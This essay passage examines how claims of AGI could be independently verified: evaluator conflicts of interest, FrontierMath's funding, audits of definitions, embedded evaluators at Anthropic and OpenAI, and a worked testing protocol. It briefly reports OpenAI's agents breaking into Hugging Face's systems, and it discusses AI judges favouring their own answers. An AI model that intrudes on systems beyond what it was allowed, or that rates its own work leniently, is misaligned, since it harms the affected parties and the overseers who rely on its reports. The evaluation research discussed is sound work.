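An ordinary user could refute a claim of AGI by finding enough simple tasks that the system fails. To confirm one, an examiner has to rule out that the test questions were in the training data, and usually only the builder has the records needed to check. Some models are never released outside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on scores for unreleased models, which METR could not have obtained without Anthropic's help. Evaluations are also becoming less accurate as systems grow more complex, according to Anka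 Reuel, the Stanford researcher who criticised Astra's launch figures, in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

The second premise has exceptions. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and tokens, the units of text they normally charge for. But evaluators can have other ties to the companies they assess. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the conflict-of-interest rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, do not cover pending job offers and cannot stop a company from using future access as leverage. In his invented example, the company an evaluator is assessing offers him a job at four times his salary, and he worries that a critical report would end both the offer and his access. The example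 shows that the rules permit such a conflict, not that any evaluator has given in to one. Still, most people who can test a leading model have something to lose by offending its builder.

METR's work at Anthropic also supports the third premise. Its main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. METR disclosed this range, but an analyst with a stake in the answer could have reported either end of it without stating anything false. A builder has similar freedom in choosing test conditions, as Astra's two scores in ARC Prize's two harnesses show.

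One reply to the whole argument is that opposed interests can check each other. OpenAI's rivals would gain from exposing a false claim of AGI, much as opposing lawyers look for weaknesses in each other's cases. If three rivals each have an independent 50% chance of exposing the claim, it survives only 12.5% of the time (0.5³). But all three may gain when the public believes that AGI has arrived, as Nvidia presumably does, or all three may have trained on the same leaked test and prefer not to discuss it. They would then stay silent for the same reason, and the claim could survive almost 50% of the time. Rivals also lack access to each other's training data. Opposition is still a useful check, but it works best when a procedure gives rivals evidence to inspect and a reason to report what they find.

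### The parts of independence

An "independent" test may mean several things, because different people can write the definition, fund the test, hold its items, run it, certify the result and revise the threshold. For instance, under OpenAI's 2025 agreement with Microsoft, a panel outside the company would have certified the result, but the definition would have stayed secret.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, shows how a test can be independent in some of these respects but not others. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024. The next month, OpenAI reported that its model o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, when the previous best was 2.0%. According to a forum post cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems still did not know then that OpenAI was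 involved.

In January 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms of OpenAI's funding. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50, still in preparation, for which it would see only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funder. Epoch AI admitted that it should have told its contributors more.

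The table compares FrontierMath at that time with the protocol that Burnell and colleagues proposed for DeepMind's ten faculties.

| Part | FrontierMath, January 2025 | DeepMind's protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the definition | Epoch AI, for mathematics only | DeepMind |
| Funds the test | OpenAI | DeepMind, through prizes for new tests |
| Holds the items | Epoch AI and OpenAI, apart from 50 solutions | Evaluators, in private |
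| Runs the test | OpenAI for o3, with Epoch AI free to repeat it | Evaluators |
| Certifies the result | Nobody outside OpenAI yet | An independent third party |
| May revise it | Epoch AI | DeepMind |

None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the solutions, but outsiders could not rule it out. The 50 held-out solutions help, because a model that relied on leaked answers should do worse on those problems than on the rest. With only 50 problems, though, the comparison would reveal heavy reliance on leaks but could easily miss slight reliance. A model able to solve 25% of such problems would score between about 13% and 37% on a random set of 50 in roughly 95% of cases. OpenAI could also have paid mathematicians to solve the 50 problems, since it would have the text of the problems.

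Repeating the test was more informative. When Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. The gap shows that the earlier 25.2% was a poor guide to what customers would get. It is not evidence of cheating, because, as Epoch AI noted, OpenAI may have used more computing power, a better harness or a different selection of problems. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists a later donation from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, for a pilot of problems that mathematicians have not yet solved, which therefore have no solutions to leak.

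DeepMind's protocol is better on certification, because a third party would audit both the tasks and the results. But an auditor could confirm every score and still be applying DeepMind's idea of intelligence. Google also owns both DeepMind and Kaggle, where DeepMind ran its competition for new tests. The list of ten faculties does not obviously favour Google's models, since requiring all ten makes it harder for any model to qualify. But a strict standard can still benefit a company when a rival seems closest to meeting a looser one.

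### Auditing the definition itself

Aguilera Briones designed his framework, DAF-AGI, which he published as a preprint in June 2026, to examine definitions before anyone applies them. It grades each definition low, partial or high on five criteria:

- *Testability*: could competent people agree on whether a system had passed?
- *Generality*: does the definition require breadth across fields fixed in advance, or success in conditions the system was not prepared for?
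- *Autonomy*: is it explicit about whether the system must set its own goals?
- *Standard*: does it say which humans, or what other standard, the system has to match?
- *Stability*: does the same rule give comparable results over time, with changes applying only to later results?

A separate governance audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may revise the rule. Aguilera Briones does not grade these facts, because an author with a stake in the verdict can still write a good definition. He also keeps the five grades separate, because a total would hide the disagreements he wants to expose.

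He graded one definition from each of five families. The grades help explain why the definitions lead to different conclusions about the claim that the systems of 2024 and 2025 were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| Definition | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Standard | Stability | Is the claim right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats people at chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if the tasks are broad enough |
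| OpenAI's Charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Cannot tell |
| DeepMind's Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No |
| Cattell-Horn-Carroll score | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |

The first and fourth definitions can both use a well-educated adult as the standard. Under the first, a system qualifies by beating that adult at tasks the claimant selects. Under the fourth, it has to match the adult across all ten domains, including memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero. Aguilera Briones thinks the claim sounds convincing because it combines the fourth definition's standard with the first definition's easier test.

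The only definition that supports the claim also has the lowest grades, but the grades come from one person, who also chose the definitions and the criteria. He concedes that nobody has yet checked whether other raters would agree, and that he would benefit professionally if institutions adopted his ideas. The check would take little work, since the table contains only 25 grades: 8 high, 13 partial and 4 low. A second rater who assigned grades at random in those proportions would match about 40% of them, so 60% agreement would be only a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Until someone does this check, the audit is the more dependable half of the framework, since anyone can look up who wrote a definition and who may change it.

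### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and Altman promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI. More than 100 people then signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories wanted evaluators to control what they publish and be free to report disagreements with one another or with a company's employees. A company should not own its evaluators, do other significant business with them or make their pay depend on what they find.

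Anthropic's first choice, the consulting firm Accenture, did not meet these conditions. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and already runs a joint business group with it, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. METR came closer to meeting them. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees were embedded at the company, with access to internal tools roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR may say publicly if it finds the redactions excessive. Evaluators with less access have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit, needs Anthropic's permission to publish its reviews, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six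 METR researchers employee-level access*.

On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several safety researchers said the terms fell well short of Altman's promise. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, for example, and Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* let Apollo publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something,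 Apollo may say so, which at least lets readers see where the evidence stops.

The engagements are also short, at four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter.

These assessors are examining safety rather than whether any system is an AGI, but a test of AGI would need much the same access. It could also use a method from Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in which the developer states its claims and the evaluators try to verify or falsify them. Brockman's claim would first need to be much more precise.

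Giving an evaluator access does not by itself let the public check the results. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its 11-week assessment of the company, which was separate from the embedded programme. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details could help other companies speed up. Readers therefore have to trust METR, rather than Anthropic, about the evidence they cannot see.

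They have some reason to, because METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public, which makes its agreement better evidence than that of an evaluator that never disagrees. In May METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

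### AI systems as judges

Evaluators increasingly need AI to examine AI. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The three researchers who investigated had too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They admitted that such agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI.

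Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research that Claude leads under human supervision. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and noted that its own models had made the ratings.

Suppose that Claude led 20% of the work in August, and that the rater misjudged 10% of the tasks Claude led and 10% of those it didn't. The index would be 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10, or 26%. But a constant error of that size cannot explain the rise, because it would have put the index at 10% or more in February. Part of the rise could still be rating error if a newer and more generous model did the August ratings, or if the later work was harder to judge. Anthropic could check by having people and another company's model rate tasks from both months without knowing the dates.

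Researchers have measured how much models favour their own answers. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and that an early version of Claude gave its own a win rate about 25% higher, but they had too little data to be sure that this was bias. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng trained models to recognise their own summaries, and found that the better a model recognised them, the more strongly it preferred them.

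A model may prefer its own answers because they are better or just because they are its own. In 2025 Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues distinguished these cases by using questions with checkable answers. Strong models' preference for their own answers was often justified, but models still tended to prefer their own answers when those were wrong. The experiments compared answers, not accounts of who led a piece of research, so they give a reason to check Anthropic's index but don't show how to correct it. The computability result about self-certification is not relevant here, because it rules out only a procedure that judges every possible system correctly.

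An AI judge from another company would remove self-preference but not other errors, such as the leniency of the judge that the Center for AI Safety tried on freelance projects. People therefore have to grade at least a random sample of the same work, so that everyone can see how often the AI judge is wrong.

### How scientists settle claims to new elements

Physicists and chemists have long had to judge claims from laboratories that badly wanted a particular verdict. From the 1960s, teams at Berkeley in California and Dubna in the Soviet Union disputed who had first made several of the heaviest elements, and a West German team at Darmstadt later made its own claims. In the mid-1980s the international unions of physics and chemistry set up a joint working group of nine scientists, none from those three countries. The group published its criteria in 1991 and its verdicts in 1993, together with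 the laboratories' responses.

Under the criteria, a team has to show beyond reasonable doubt that it has made a nucleus with a number of protons nobody had identified before, and that the nucleus lasts at least 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. Later joint working parties have turned down promising claims. A Japanese team made one atom of element 113 in 2004 and another in 2005, but the working party found the evidence insufficient in 2011. The team made a third atom in 2012, and the unions recognised the discovery in December 2015.

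Failed replications also exposed a false claim to have discovered element 118. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory announced the discovery in 1999, but neither other laboratories nor Berkeley itself could repeat the result. Berkeley withdrew the claim and later concluded that a member of the team had fabricated data.

Claims of AGI are harder to settle than claims to have discovered a new element. Everyone agrees that an element is defined by its number of protons, whereas half of the dispute over AGI is about its definition. An AI system may also have been trained on the test, and it can change when its developer releases an update. Researchers who claim a new element publish the measurements behind the claim, while AI companies keep training data secret. Very little depended on the 11 years between the first atom of element 113 and its recognition, but a regulator deciding on safeguards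 for a possible AGI could not wait that long. AGI claims can still be judged as element claims are, by setting the criteria first and choosing judges who have no laboratory of their own to defend.

### A worked protocol

The following protocol tests the claim that a system can learn unfamiliar work as well as an ordinary adult. All its numbers are illustrative.

1. A panel with no financial ties to any builder publishes the definition and the pass mark. The system counts as an AGI if it matches the median newcomer in at least 24 of 30 tasks. AI companies pay into a common fund in advance, and the panel chooses the testing laboratories by lot, so that no builder can reward or punish an examiner.
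2. The panel fixes the human baseline. Thirty adults with at least an upper secondary education will attempt each task, with the same instructions, tools and practice time as the system. Anyone who gives up stays in the sample and counts as a failure.
3. The builder hands over one fixed version of the model, its harness and its tools. Nobody may update the system or help it after that.
4. The builder, a group of known sceptics, and professionals chosen by lot each write 30 tasks. The panel removes any task that most people in a small trial cannot learn, draws 20 at random from each group's remaining tasks, and divides them into two sets of 30, with ten tasks from each group in each set. It keeps them all secret.
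5. Two laboratories each run one set, on computers the builder cannot monitor. Human experts grade the work without knowing whether a person or the machine did it.
6. Each member of the panel publishes a verdict with reasons, and the builder and the sceptics reply in the same document. Any change to the pass mark applies only to later systems.

The pass mark separates weak systems from strong ones fairly well. A system that can match newcomers in 60% of all such tasks would pass one set about 1.7% of the time, and one that can match them in 90% would pass about 97% of the time. The stronger system is therefore about 57 times as likely to pass one set. If a system has to pass both sets, the chances become about 0.03% and 95%, provided no single flaw, such as hidden human help, affects both. A system that can match newcomers in 80% of tasks would pass one set only about 61% of the time, so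 the panel should publish the number of tasks passed as well as the verdict.

The baseline needs 1,800 attempts by people. At three days each and $200 a day, the attempts would cost about $1.1 million, a small sum for companies of this size.

The panel should also report the results separately for each group of task-writers, because the builder could have planned its tasks while still training the system. Suppose that in the first set the system succeeds in all ten of the builder's tasks, nine of the professionals' and four of the sceptics'. Its total is 23, so it fails by one. The sceptics may have found a real weakness, or they may have written tasks that depend on something other than learning. After the verdict, the panel publishes the tasks, and anyone can examine the seven the system failed.
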